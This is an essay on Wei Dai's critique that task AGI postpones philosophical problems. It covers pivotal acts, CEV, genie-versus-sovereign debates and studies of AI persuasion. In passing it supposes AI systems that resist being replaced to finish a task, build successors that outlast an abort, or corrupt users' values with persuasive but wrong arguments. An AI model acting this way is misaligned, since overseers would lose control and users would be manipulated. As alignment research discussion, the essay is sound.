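# Wei Dai's Critique of Task AGI as Postponing Metaphilosophical Problems

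## What a task AGI is and what it leaves undecided

A task AGI is a proposed advanced AI that carries out limited orders from people and has no long-term goals of its own. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a human can do. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what their makers intend. Its main advocate was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that anyone would build an AI fit to run the future unsupervised on the first try. He thought it less hopeless to build an AI that did one large job and stopped, and that a well-chosen job would give people time to work out the remaining problems.

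Wei Dai wrote the Crypto++ cryptography library and b-money, an early design for digital cash. In 2009 Dai proposed updateless decision theory, an account of how a rational agent should choose. Since 2013 Dai has argued, in scattered posts and comments on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, that a good future depends on answers to questions about value, reasoning and decision, and that limiting the AI leaves people to answer them who may not be ready.

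### Orders that come to an end

The standard description of a task AGI is *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, a now-defunct online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on alignment. The entry defines a task AGI as one that follows a series of orders from humans, each of limited scope. An order is limited if a bounded amount of effort and resources can complete it, and further effort would not make the outcome count as any better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of AI a genie, and Arbital treats the two terms as equivalent. Bostrom contrasts genies with sovereigns, which act on their own to pursue long-term goals in the world.

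An AI ordered to cure cancer has finished once the patients are well and the treatment works on new cases. An AI told to make the future good never finishes, because a better future is always conceivable and more resources would always help to bring it about. It also needs a view, or a way of arriving at one, about what a good future is, such as how much the welfare of animals matters or whether a short life of great happiness is better than a long one of mild contentment. A badly worded cancer order can be open-ended too. An AI that took "Make cancer as improbable as possible, forever" literally would never finish, and it could always use more resources, including those of other planets, to lower the probability further.

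Arbital gives four reasons for expecting a task AGI to be easier to make safe. First, the AI can ask its users questions before and during the task. If a candidate cure leaves patients infertile, it can ask whether that is acceptable, provided it recognizes that there is something to ask about. Second, its builders can limit its abilities to what the task requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Third, the task is limited in space and time. Fourth, specifying "cure cancer" in a way that rules out killing the patients is hard, but it might be easier than fully describing everything humans value.

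Arbital estimates that switching the target to task AGI might bring the problem down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates the remaining difficulty with an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI has to aim for pink cars rather than pink pixels in its camera feed. It must not paint everything that could conceivably be a car, or build a second AI that carries on after the first has stopped. If the operators press the abort button halfway through, any nanomachines it has released must stop as well.

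Nothing on that list requires the AI or its designers to know whether painting cars pink is a good idea. Yudkowsky hoped designers could get an AI to avoid big side effects, or to check them with the user, without first teaching it which side effects are bad. Judging whether a side effect is bad involves all of human value, but judging whether it is big may not. An AI trying to minimize its impact might still freeze everything within reach, or edit people's brains so that nobody noticed the paint. If the approach works, designers can leave most of ethics out of the engineering problem, though somebody still has to decide whether to paint the cars pink.

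### The pivotal act and what comes after it

Curing cancer, for all its merits, would not do as the one large job. Arbital's *Pivotal act* puts it on a list of events that leave the basic danger where it was, along with making a billion dollars on the stock market. Other AI projects would carry on, and one of them might build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, that nobody could control. Arbital compares the situation to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences: most cards change nothing, and the dealing goes on until an ace turns up. A pivotal act is a limited action large enough to remove the danger from other AI projects for a long time. (Arbital's own definition is wider and takes in any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later.)

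One candidate is to directly prevent hostile superintelligences from appearing, if only temporarily. Another, which Arbital describes in more detail, is for a task AGI to build a device that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers would experience about 190 years for each week that passed outside. They, rather than the AI, would still have to solve alignment, and they might fail, but they would no longer be racing the rest of the world at equal speed.

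Yudkowsky had a proposal for what to do afterward, called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a superintelligence running CEV would do what existing humans would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would act only to the extent that most people, improved in these ways, would want the same things. Similarly, if a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, a considerate host brings lemonade after inferring that the friend would ask for it if they knew what was there.

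CEV is indirect in order to avoid fixing the wrong values in place. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks who programmed their own ideals into a superintelligence would have filled the future with glorious deaths in combat, and people today may be no wiser. But CEV was never meant for the first AGI, because it gives an autonomous agent an open-ended mission and even a phrase like "know more" contains hidden value judgments. If AGI is twenty years away or less, Arbital recommends building a task AGI and using it for a fairly simple pivotal act. People could agree in advance to try CEV next. Dai discussed this ordering in a 2017 exchange about MIRI's plan.

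In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital's CEV entry that made it clearer how much unfinished philosophy the later step contains. The note credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in Bostrom's "parliamentary model", a bargaining scheme for handling uncertainty between rival ethical theories, which the entry borrows to combine people's conflicting wishes. Under that scheme, each party compares any deal with a fallback in which a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator. Suppose 1 percent of people would sincerely choose to create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the good outcome is good. If the good outcome counts as +1, the fallback is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to everybody else. That is worse than nothing, so they would do better to concede practically the whole future than to risk the fallback. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled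 out the random-dictator fallback, and added that CEV was probably not a good thing for unenhanced humans to attempt at all, even with a long time to deliberate. This leaves what should follow the pivotal act much less settled than it was in the original plan.

Arbital concedes that a task AGI brings continuing moral hazard, meaning the temptation to misuse it. Its operators face that temptation with every order they give. They could use it to cure cancer and then to seize a country, a danger that falls under what Dai later called human safety problems. With a sovereign, an autonomous AGI that neither needs nor accepts further direction, the temptation comes mainly during development, when the programmers may not yet hold any special power over others. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* accordingly describes this kind of AI as the hardest to build and the one with the least moral hazard.

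According to Arbital, Yudkowsky also suggested that people confront many of the important problems only when they imagine building a sovereign, so researchers who start with task AGI may dismiss some problems too early. The recommended habit is to list all the problems with a sovereign in mind, then check each task AGI design against the list. This worry, from an advocate of task AGI, is close to Dai's complaint. But Yudkowsky was thinking of problems that a designer might overlook, while Dai's concern extends to questions that the design deliberately leaves to its users.

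### Genie X and sovereign Y

The clearest statement of what Yudkowsky expected the limited design to save comes from a debate in the comments under Arbital's task AGI entry. The comments in the archived thread are unsigned, though some mention a Paul and an Eliezer. One later comment also survives in a signed copy dated 31 December 2015, in which Yudkowsky (2015) answers someone called Paul about the "act-based approach". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, used the same term in signed comments on Yudkowsky's pink-cars page. So Yudkowsky almost certainly wrote the comment that sets out the two scenarios, and Christiano the replies to it.

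Scenario X is an "online genie", where "online" means that humans stay involved while it runs. It takes short-term objectives from people, describes its plans and their probable consequences so that people can check them, acts conservatively, and waits for the next request. Scenario Y is a friendly sovereign running something like CEV, which decides for itself what is a good idea in the long term and does it. Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that X would be much easier to build safely, because it seemed to require solving far fewer dangerous, "philosophically fraught" problems. But he allowed that if nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies, going from X to Y might add only 1 percent to the difficulty.

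Christiano doubted that human involvement made a genie much safer. He proposed that for any working genie, one could build a variant that consults its users only occasionally and otherwise predicts what they would have told it. With good enough predictions, the variant should be about as safe, and wrong guesses about people would mostly produce regrettable but ordinary mistakes. The variant would also need less human attention. A genie needs a human for every medium-term or long-term decision, the human may need AI advice to make that decision, and the advice depends on further human decisions, so the demand for human attention can grow exponentially.

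Yudkowsky expected the predictions to fail at the moments that mattered most, because agents can differ in ways that no amount of careful reflection would lead them to correct. They can differ in their ultimate values, for example, or in how readily they give in to blackmail or to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises an astronomically large reward but has only a minute probability of delivering it. An AI that is superb at well-specified problems may differ from humans in these respects in ways they would hate, which was Yudkowsky's reason for keeping humans in the loop. He illustrated the point with ten barrels that only the human can look into. Nine hold red balls, and the human calls each of them red. The AI reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth, but that barrel is full of white balls.

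Under X, then, the fraught questions remain with the users, mostly as intuitions that nobody has had to spell out. Elsewhere in the Arbital thread, Yudkowsky explains that a genie carries out short-term goals that the programmers select, which will be good "if the programmers have successfully linked short-term goals to long-term outcomes". The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether they make that link, though Christiano pointed out that the humans would have other genies to help them. The comparison of X with Y is persuasive about how much anyone must solve to build the machine safely, but it does not settle how much people must solve for the future to go well.

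Part of what task AGI postpones belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. Suppose two people knew all the facts, reasoned faultlessly and still disagreed about whether animal suffering matters. Would one of them be mistaken? On Arbital's account of CEV, both could be speaking the truth, because "right", when a given person uses the word, means whatever that person's extrapolated volition favors. Arbital presents this as the only stance that gives consistent answers to the standard questions of metaethics. Many philosophers would dispute that, and if moral truth does not depend on what anyone would want, an AI could carry out CEV exactly and still do something wrong.

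Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed. Mathematicians can run a formal proof through a checker, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a philosophical argument. If a clever argument persuades someone to ignore future generations, it is unclear whether that person has learned something or only met a persuasive speaker. The users of a genie can have it cure cancer without an opinion on any of this, but to decide what to do with the centuries after a pivotal act, they must at least bet on an answer.

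### Where the plan stands

MIRI no longer counts on alignment research to arrive in time. Its website says that its efforts failed to prevent the current emergency and that, at the present rate, the leading companies will succeed before anyone has solved alignment. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), its research scientists believe that smarter-than-human AI this decade would result in an unprecedented catastrophe. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* accordingly said that policy and communications would likely take priority over research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team, has since set out draft terms for halting dangerous advances in capability while keeping current, safe AI applications available. MIRI (2026) was still arguing for a prohibition in May.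 Such a treaty would achieve part of the pivotal act's purpose by political means, since it would hold off other projects for a while, and it would also leave the philosophical problems to people.

Commercial AI now resembles a genie, at least on the surface. The big developers sell assistants that take an instruction, work on it and wait for the next one, although nobody has shown that these systems' goals are bounded in Arbital's sense. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* argues that developers will probably try to build an AGI that follows instructions before they try to build a sovereign with human values, and that they will probably try the instruction-following AGI even if it won't work.

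## Wei Dai's argument that the problems are postponed, not solved

Dai began making the argument before MIRI had a task AGI plan. In 2013 MIRI still hoped to build a sovereign, which it called a Friendly AI, and Dai's early posts are about that plan. Much of the reasoning carries over to task AGI, but Dai rarely spelled out how. In 2017 Dai partly withdrew the objection after someone pointed out that MIRI's plan had changed.

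### Three ways to handle the philosophy

Dai (2013), in *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, distinguished two goals that people tended to conflate. "AI safety" meant making sure that a particular AI doesn't cause a disaster. "Friendly AI" meant working out what kind of AI to build so that as little as possible of the universe's potential value is wasted. An AI that painted all the cars pink and then stopped, without hurting anyone, would achieve the first goal without advancing the second.

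Dai thought an AI built for the second goal would need a full solution to moral philosophy to know which arrangements of matter, or perhaps which processes, are most valuable. Moral philosophy depends in turn on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. For example, nobody can say how much a simulated person's pain matters without a view on whether the simulation feels any. Without answers in decision theory, epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and the philosophy of mathematics as well, the AI might go on making poor decisions for eternity, so it would need to solve more or less the whole of philosophy.

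The builders could try to solve all these problems first and write the solutions into the AI, an approach Dai called normative AI. But philosophers have worked on some of them for centuries without settling them. The builders would also have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI might meet. They can foresee a few, such as what to do about agents that can copy themselves, but they have no way of knowing what the others are. In a follow-up post, *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Dai asked what could justify a team's belief that it had complete and correct solutions to so many problems, given how past attempts had gone.

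A "black-box metaphilosophical AI" would use the minds of human philosophers to solve the problems, without anyone understanding how those philosophers reason well. Dai objected that it is hard to test or debug something nobody understands. The existing designs, including one of Christiano's, also seemed to need superhuman power before they could produce any philosophy, so nobody could test them safely, and it was unclear what would stop one from causing a disaster before it became philosophically competent. Christiano replied in the comments that the designs should also work at human level or below.

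Dai found "white-box metaphilosophical AI" the most promising approach. Its builders would understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it down as an algorithm. They could then raise the AI's power slowly and watch whether its philosophy improved, while it was still too weak to outsmart anyone. Few people have tried this, so there is no strong evidence that it is beyond human ability, but Dai saw no progress on it.

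One commenter doubted that a white box was possible. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that plausible-looking assumptions lead to the "repugnant conclusion", that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. People looked for a way out because the conclusion struck them as wrong, not because logic required it. If philosophy generally works like that, an algorithm for doing it must already contain human values, and its builders would again have to solve ethics in advance or copy a philosopher.

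Dai concluded that people probably can't solve these problems with high confidence until they are significantly smarter. Dai therefore wanted to raise human intelligence first, for instance by embryo selection or cloning, which requires only ordinary science and doesn't have to work on the first try. This plan also postpones the philosophy, so Dai presumably didn't think postponement was wrong in itself. The critique instead concerns who will have to answer the questions later and whether they will be able to.

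### Leaving the universe for later

A commenter called cousin_it would have accepted something close to a task AGI: an AI that makes people on Earth better off and leaves them free to take over the rest of the universe later. Dai asked how such an AI would prevent three things. Uploads, people whose minds run as software, might copy themselves until each copy had barely enough to live on. Settlers might race into space and use up most of its resources on the way. Somebody might also privately run a simulation full of people who suffer.

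The answer was that humans would cause all three, so an AI on Earth could prevent them directly. Cousin_it agreed that the AI needed power over people but not over the universe. Someone else asked whether delaying the takeover of the universe by 300 years would do much harm. One reply said this would depend on whether anyone could escape the AI's reach in the meantime and build an AI that didn't wait. Another commenter argued that if the AI doesn't control humanity, some other human-built AI will probably take over the universe, and if it does control humanity, "why are we waiting?"

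By this stage the modest AI has become something like a world government. To stop private hells, it or its operators must be able to tell which simulations contain anyone who can suffer, which is one of the questions the operators meant to postpone. They could get by with less philosophy if they temporarily banned all such simulations, but somebody would still have to decide when to lift the ban.

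One commenter in the thread leaned toward negative utilitarianism, which prioritizes reducing suffering, and didn't accept that wasted potential was the thing to worry about. Dai answered that preventing suffering on an astronomical scale would require solving the same philosophical problems. Dai also admitted writing the post on behalf of one "faction" in a divided moral outlook, the one that sets no upper limit on how much good is possible.

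Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong regular, thought the difficulty was mostly about security. If there were no danger of catastrophe, people could take as long as they liked over the philosophy, or make themselves smarter first. Nesov proposed defining the AI's goal with a program that contains accurate brain emulations of a whole research team. The AI should do whatever the team eventually concludes. At the start the AI wouldn't know what its goal amounted to, but it would still have reason to protect the program, remove outside threats and let the team finish.

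Dai objected that the AI would need superhuman power to acquire enough computing resources to run the team, so again nobody could test the arrangement beforehand. Nesov replied that people could develop and test the emulations themselves, and that the AI only had to evaluate a program, an ability they could test on simpler programs first. Dai admitted misunderstanding the idea but still doubted the timing, because cruder emulations or brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before accurate emulations did. Arbital's later idea of having a task AGI build the brain scanner partly addresses that worry, but it relies on the AI to copy people faithfully.

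An even older LessWrong thread, *How much friendliness is enough*, had asked whether an AI needs human values if it is told only to prove the Riemann hypothesis and stay in its box. One commenter came close to making the whole critique, writing that even if nobody builds a Friendly AI, humanity might eventually have godlike powers and would have to solve the same problems to figure out what it wanted to do with them.

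### The concession of 2017

In 2017 the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor posted an analysis of why Christiano and MIRI disagreed about how to align AI. Dai replied that they disagreed about two separate questions, and that Dai was more pessimistic than either side on both. The first was whether an aligned AI could keep up with unaligned ones. The second, for which Dai coined the term "metaphilosophical paternalism", was how much outside support and error correction people need before they can be expected to work out their actual values, and how hard that support would be to design.

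Dai understood MIRI to think that people needed a great deal of support and that providing it was hard but probably feasible. Christiano had come to expect people to cope in a much harsher setting, reading possibly hostile messages from superintelligent AIs under time pressure. Dai thought both views were too optimistic, because we know almost nothing about metaphilosophy beyond the fact that some human brains do philosophy. Where people can't check their ideas by experiment or proof, their views tend to diverge, as in politics and religion. Dai estimated that even after somebody found a workable approach, it would probably take many decades to understand metaphilosophy well enough to build something like CEV. Decades after economists and statisticians adopted expected utility and prior probabilities, people are still confused about how expected utility applies to bargaining and what prior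 probabilities are.

Another participant then reminded Dai that Yudkowsky now favored task AGI over CEV for the first AGI. Dai had forgotten this. If the plan was to buy enough time to work on CEV at leisure, Dai wrote, "possibly I have much less disagreement" with MIRI about paternalism than it had seemed.

The concession depends on that "if". Dai added that Yudkowsky had apparently never written down why he changed his mind, or how he meant to use a task AGI. The first complaint was a little unfair, since Arbital had by then given reasons for thinking a task AGI would be easier to make safe, but the second was fair. The concession also didn't address Dai's doubts about whether aligned AI could compete. Dai and Christiano then debated at length in the thread whether people could deliberate safely in the meantime.

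It is not entirely certain when Yudkowsky changed his mind. In the comments under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai's 2025 post revisiting these old debates, one participant tentatively put the switch around 2016. Dai had an AI research tool compile a history, which pointed to 2014 or 2015. The earlier dates fit better with Yudkowsky's defense of genies in December 2015.

### Why waiting might be right

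A late comment in the 2017 thread, apparently by Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, put the plan more bluntly than Arbital does. Soares begged people not to attempt CEV with the first AI smarter than humans. He wanted them to build the least powerful system that could stabilize the situation and "buy a whole lot of time" in which people could work out what should come next. He said he might be more optimistic than Dai about finding a good way to extrapolate what people want, but he thought nobody should try it first either way.

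This is a good reply because the slower philosophy is, the worse it would be to build a sovereign now and the more valuable extra time becomes. Dai's estimate of many decades therefore counts in favor of the plan. Dai had made much the same point in 2013, in the thread under *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, telling Christiano that normative and white-box designs could eventually earn more confidence than black-box ones. Dai added that people should wait for those designs if they had the option. Christiano went further, and his best guess was that without time pressure, people should think for a very long time with essentially no help from AI.

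A limited AI is also easier to replace. Suppose that after a hundred years of thought people discover that an AI should make decisions on different principles. As one participant in the 2017 thread pointed out, a sovereign built in ignorance of those principles might be unable even to represent them, so nobody could tell it what to change. People could retire a task AGI and build something better. Another participant objected that limited scope doesn't guarantee that an AI can be replaced: an AI with broad scope might step aside if its users wanted it to, while one with a narrow task might refuse because stepping aside would interrupt the task. The first participant answered that "limited" had to include limits in time, and that the AI should settle no more than a small part of the future. An AI limited in that way would be easier to replace, though a pivotal act that shapes the next few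 centuries is hard to fit within that limit.

The same thread included a warning that, if people plan to wait, whatever keeps the world safe in the meantime must not forbid changes based on ideas its designers would have rejected. Otherwise people could spend a century on philosophy and then not be allowed to act on their conclusions.

In 2025 Dai addressed the task AGI plan directly, in a comment under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Dai would give a bit less weight to the danger of relying on home-made metaethics when objecting to this plan, although even a task AGI depends on some philosophy, such as decision theory. Dai's bigger objection was that there were no good tasks to give it. If the AI burned all the GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, everyone would start making new ones the next day and the race would resume. Yudkowsky kept the task he actually had in mind secret,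 and Dai, who apparently knew it, thought it had similar problems. Dai still wants a delay, and judged in a recent post in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that some AI risks probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. One is the risk of mistreating AI systems, since treating them well may depend on understanding consciousness.

### Five ways for the philosophy to go right

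The fullest general statement of Dai's worry is a short one. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argued that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard, and listed the ways in which AI might still turn out well:

1. People solve all the important problems in advance and program in the solutions.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
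3. The AI learns to do philosophy from humans, or uses simulated humans to do it.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone colonizes space. Humanity then spends thousands or millions of years on the problems, perhaps with AI help. This is the "long reflection".
5. AIs are corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and help their users stay in charge. Some users care about getting the philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe, with a fair share of the universe, until they do.

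The first three scenarios repeat the 2013 approaches. Other people had since suggested the long reflection and the corrigible AIs, which made Dai slightly more optimistic. But the last scenario works only if enough users care and nobody's ignorance of philosophy causes a disaster in the meantime. Dai found it hard to see any of the five coming about without something going wrong, given competition, the difficulty of coordinating, and what Dai calls human safety problems (the ways people's values and judgment can fail under new powers, new situations or manipulation).

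Task AGI isn't on the list. It fits best as a way to reach the long reflection, with a pivotal act replacing the worldwide agreement. A small group would impose the halt. It wouldn't have to persuade everyone, but it would hold a great deal of power. If the group keeps giving the AI orders afterward, the corrigible scenario also applies, and the group has to meet its conditions. A later attempt at CEV would be a version of letting the AI learn philosophy from humans.

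One reader complained that lists of the only possible ways forward usually show a lack of imagination. Dai replied that these were the approaches people had thought of so far, and that the difficulty of all of them is some evidence that the problem is hard. The researcher Rohin Shah was more hopeful that corrigible AIs with careful overseers would be enough.

### The argument step by step

Dai never set the critique of task AGI out as a single argument. The following is a reconstruction from the posts and comments above.

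1. Whether the long-term future goes well depends on answering hard philosophical questions correctly, or at least correctly enough.
2. A task AGI can do its job without answering most of these questions, and its designers needn't answer them either.
3. So people will still face them after the pivotal act, and will answer them deliberately or by default.
4. People answer such questions slowly and unreliably, and will probably need many decades or longer.
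5. The time that a task AGI buys will probably run out first.
6. Even with enough time, people with powerful AI at their disposal may lose the values and judgment they need to find the answers.

Conclusion: a task AGI that works exactly as intended doesn't by itself make a good long-term future likely.

The 2017 concession affects only premise 5. That premise is false if a pivotal act lets people work at leisure, but Dai's remark about burning GPUs is a reason to think the premise is true. The conclusion could still hold without premise 5, because premise 6 would be enough to support it. Dai developed the idea in premise 6 mostly after 2017, in writing about human safety problems. Premise 4 rests on Dai's estimate for understanding metaphilosophy well enough to build CEV, which may be more understanding than people need to avoid serious mistakes.

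The best way to reject the argument altogether is to challenge premise 1. William_S, a commenter on the 2019 post, suggested that a "pretty good" future might need far less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai agreed that there was a significant chance of getting lucky in this way but didn't think it sensible to rely on it. William_S was persuaded that neglecting philosophy risked losing a lot of value, which is a weaker claim than that a decent future requires it.

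Dai has since come to see the postponement as a habit of the whole field. In a 2025 comment on the "founder effects" that Yudkowsky left on AI alignment, Dai described the inherited view that metaethics is already solved, that researchers can "punt on values for now", and that decision theory is the open problem they really need to solve. Dai had argued against this view over the years, but perhaps not hard enough, having benefited from its emphasis on decision theory, Dai's own subject.

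## What can go wrong while the problems wait

The idea that people may lose their judgment once they have powerful AI comes mainly from a short 2018 post in which Dai compared people to machine learning systems. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photos can fail on unusual ones, and someone looking for its weak points can make it mislabel a picture of a cat with changes too slight for a person to notice. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust, and suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small and hard-to-define range of situations. Dai calls such failures "human safety problems", and they can happen even when an AI does exactly what its users ask.

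### Four ways for values to fail

First, a task AGI may give its users new powers before they have learned to use them. Most people have views on when it is all right to lie to a friend, but few have views on how many copies of a person there should be. If they suddenly had to decide based on their values, their answers might be more or less random. Dai has since added the example of a technology that lets people fix their values permanently, which many might use to show loyalty to a religion or ideology. A later government can reverse a bad economic policy, but people who have locked in their values will no longer want to unlock them.

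An AI could also offer options that some part of the mind can't resist, such as far more powerful versions of video games and social media. Building such a product is a limited task, and a check for unwanted side effects might miss the harm because the user asked for the product.

The third danger arises when an AI searches millions of possible plans for the ones its user likes best. Along with good plans, it will find some that score highly because they exploit a blind spot in the user's judgment, and a wider search will find more of both. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities already exploit such a blind spot by appealing to the part of the mind that judges whether we are helping.

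Finally, an AI that sincerely wants to help might produce philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. This weakens one of the reasons given on Arbital for why a task AGI is easier to make safe, which is that it can ask its users questions. Dai pointed out that an AI may not know how to ask about an unfamiliar moral choice without corrupting the person it asks. If it is too cautious to ask, it may be unable to decide anything.

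Value corruption here means a change in a person's values that the person would reject on careful reflection. One commenter wondered how values could be wrong by their own standards. Dai answered that a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain seems more arbitrary than one learned in childhood, and that a random response to an alien situation is more like the cosmic ray. Another commenter argued that if people can never recognize these errors, nobody can solve the problem, and if they can, their values are safe. But people might recognize an error only after ten years of reflection, when they have already used a task AGI to do something permanent.

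A third commenter thought explicit reasoning should catch many mistakes that intuition misses. Dai agreed that the two can check each other, and that this often protects people from being exploited by others. But it didn't protect everyone from Nazism or cults, and Dai doubted it would work against much more capable persuaders.

Somebody might also corrupt people's values on purpose. Dai thought attackers would have the advantage, because an AI can easily measure whether its target has adopted the desired values, while a defender must first work out how manipulation differs from useful information. People with simple, fixed values can tell an AI to block every message that might change those values, but people who think their values may be mistaken would lose the chance to improve them by doing so. Christiano agreed in the comments that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating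 values. A pivotal act would remove most hostile AIs, but it wouldn't stop the users of a task AGI from using it against each other or the public.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

There is now good evidence that AI can change people's minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

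When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speeds and messages of about 50 words, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The AI's lead therefore seems to come largely from supplying more information faster. This advantage may matter less in metaethics, where there are fewer facts to supply, although an AI could still produce philosophical arguments faster than anyone can check them.

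Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slower method. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations compared with an ordinary chatbot, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a two-way policy question. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

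Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla concluded that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside studies. These findings are less reassuring for users of a task AGI, who would ask for its advice and read its arguments on purpose.

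These are changes in opinion about policies, and people can change their minds about a tax because they learned a new fact, without changing what they care about. Hackenburg and colleagues also took their second rating right after the conversation. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports effects that lasted up to 21 days, but the AI made people less confident in their views and didn't strengthen those views. None of these measurements shows whether people would endorse the change after careful reflection, so we can't use them to distinguish value corruption from learning.

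Warning people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them helps somewhat. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot was less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested when people first saw a card stating its persuasive purpose and exact instructions. But an AI that sincerely offers a bad argument has no instructions to persuade that could be disclosed. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Dai's worry about wrong arguments applies even to persuasion in this sense, because people may inspect the reasons and miss the mistake.

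### An order to shut down unsafe AI

In a 2019 comment on another of Dai's posts, the AI researcher David Krueger gave an example of a pivotal order. The AI was to give its user the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, disturb the existing world order as little as possible, and interpret all of this as the user intended.

Even if the AI obeys perfectly, the user still has to decide which projects are unsafe. A company about to lose control of a superintelligence is an easy case. But a government might be building an obedient AI that is safe for itself and dangerous for its neighbors, or some philosophers might want to build a sovereign because they believe they have solved ethics. If any of the systems are conscious, shutting them down might amount to killing them. Minimizing disruption also protects whatever exists at the time, including dictatorships and factory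 farms, until the user decides otherwise. The AI can't follow the user's intentions about such cases if the user has never formed any.

Earlier in the discussion, Dai asked what the users of such an AI would do next. They would control an extremely powerful machine that takes orders, governments would want to seize it, and their unilateral act would have destabilized world politics. Under that pressure, they might gradually come to see any project that threatened their power as unsafe, and sincerely believe they were only being careful.

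Krueger was disputing a table in which Dai had compared several ways that AI might turn out well. One was the "Sovereign Singleton", a single sovereign that takes over the world and runs it according to human values. Another was the "Pivotal Tool", a task AGI or question-answering AI used for a pivotal act. Dai's ratings of the two differ in three respects:

| | Sovereign Singleton | Pivotal Tool |
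|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | High | Low |
| Difficulty of the AI safety problems | Very high | Medium |
| Reliance on human safety | Low | High |

Otherwise Dai rated the tool and the sovereign the same. Both need a large lead over competing AIs, for example, but not strong global coordination. Choosing the tool makes the engineering easier but the outcome more dependent on people. Dai said the ratings for difficulty and human safety were subjective, and different plans rely on different aspects of human safety. The sovereign's low rating for reliance on human safety also looks generous, since its builders have to choose whose values it should follow and how to extrapolate them.

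Krueger thought the tool's reliance on human safety should be low, though he found that row of the table confusing. He imagined highly competent, careful people using the tool in a way that prevented the problems Dai had described. Another participant replied that Krueger was estimating how likely people were to fail, while the row was about how much depended on them. A patient, for example, relies on even a very good surgeon. Krueger said he couldn't judge without a clearer definition of human safety.

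The reply is enough to defend the rating, but Krueger's question matters more for deciding whether to go ahead, because a plan that relies heavily on people can still be a good bet if those people are reliable. However, people who are careful before they have a task AGI may not stay careful once they have one.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepted that people's judgment can fail badly, but disagreed with Dai about how much this should affect alignment work. In their debates in 2016 and 2017, he rejected the view that people must answer a wide range of philosophical questions before building AI because they would have to lock in the answers when they built it. He was fairly confident that alignment and metaphilosophy are separate problems, and that worries about metaphilosophy shouldn't much reduce enthusiasm for his alignment work.

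More tentatively, he thought that philosophical errors would do only modest harm over the next "subjective century", a hundred years as experienced by the people or other minds living through it. He acknowledged that people might accept too much risk of extinction for the sake of speed, mishandle the possibility of strange physics, or bargain badly. He also thought Dai overestimated how much AI would speed up technology relative to philosophy. He said he might become more enthusiastic about philosophy research if he changed his mind on these points.

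The scanned researchers in Arbital's example would get through a subjective century in a small fraction of that time outside. This helps if only the researchers speed up, because they could do a century of thinking before the rest of the world did much, but if everyone else speeds up too, Christiano's estimate covers very little calendar time.

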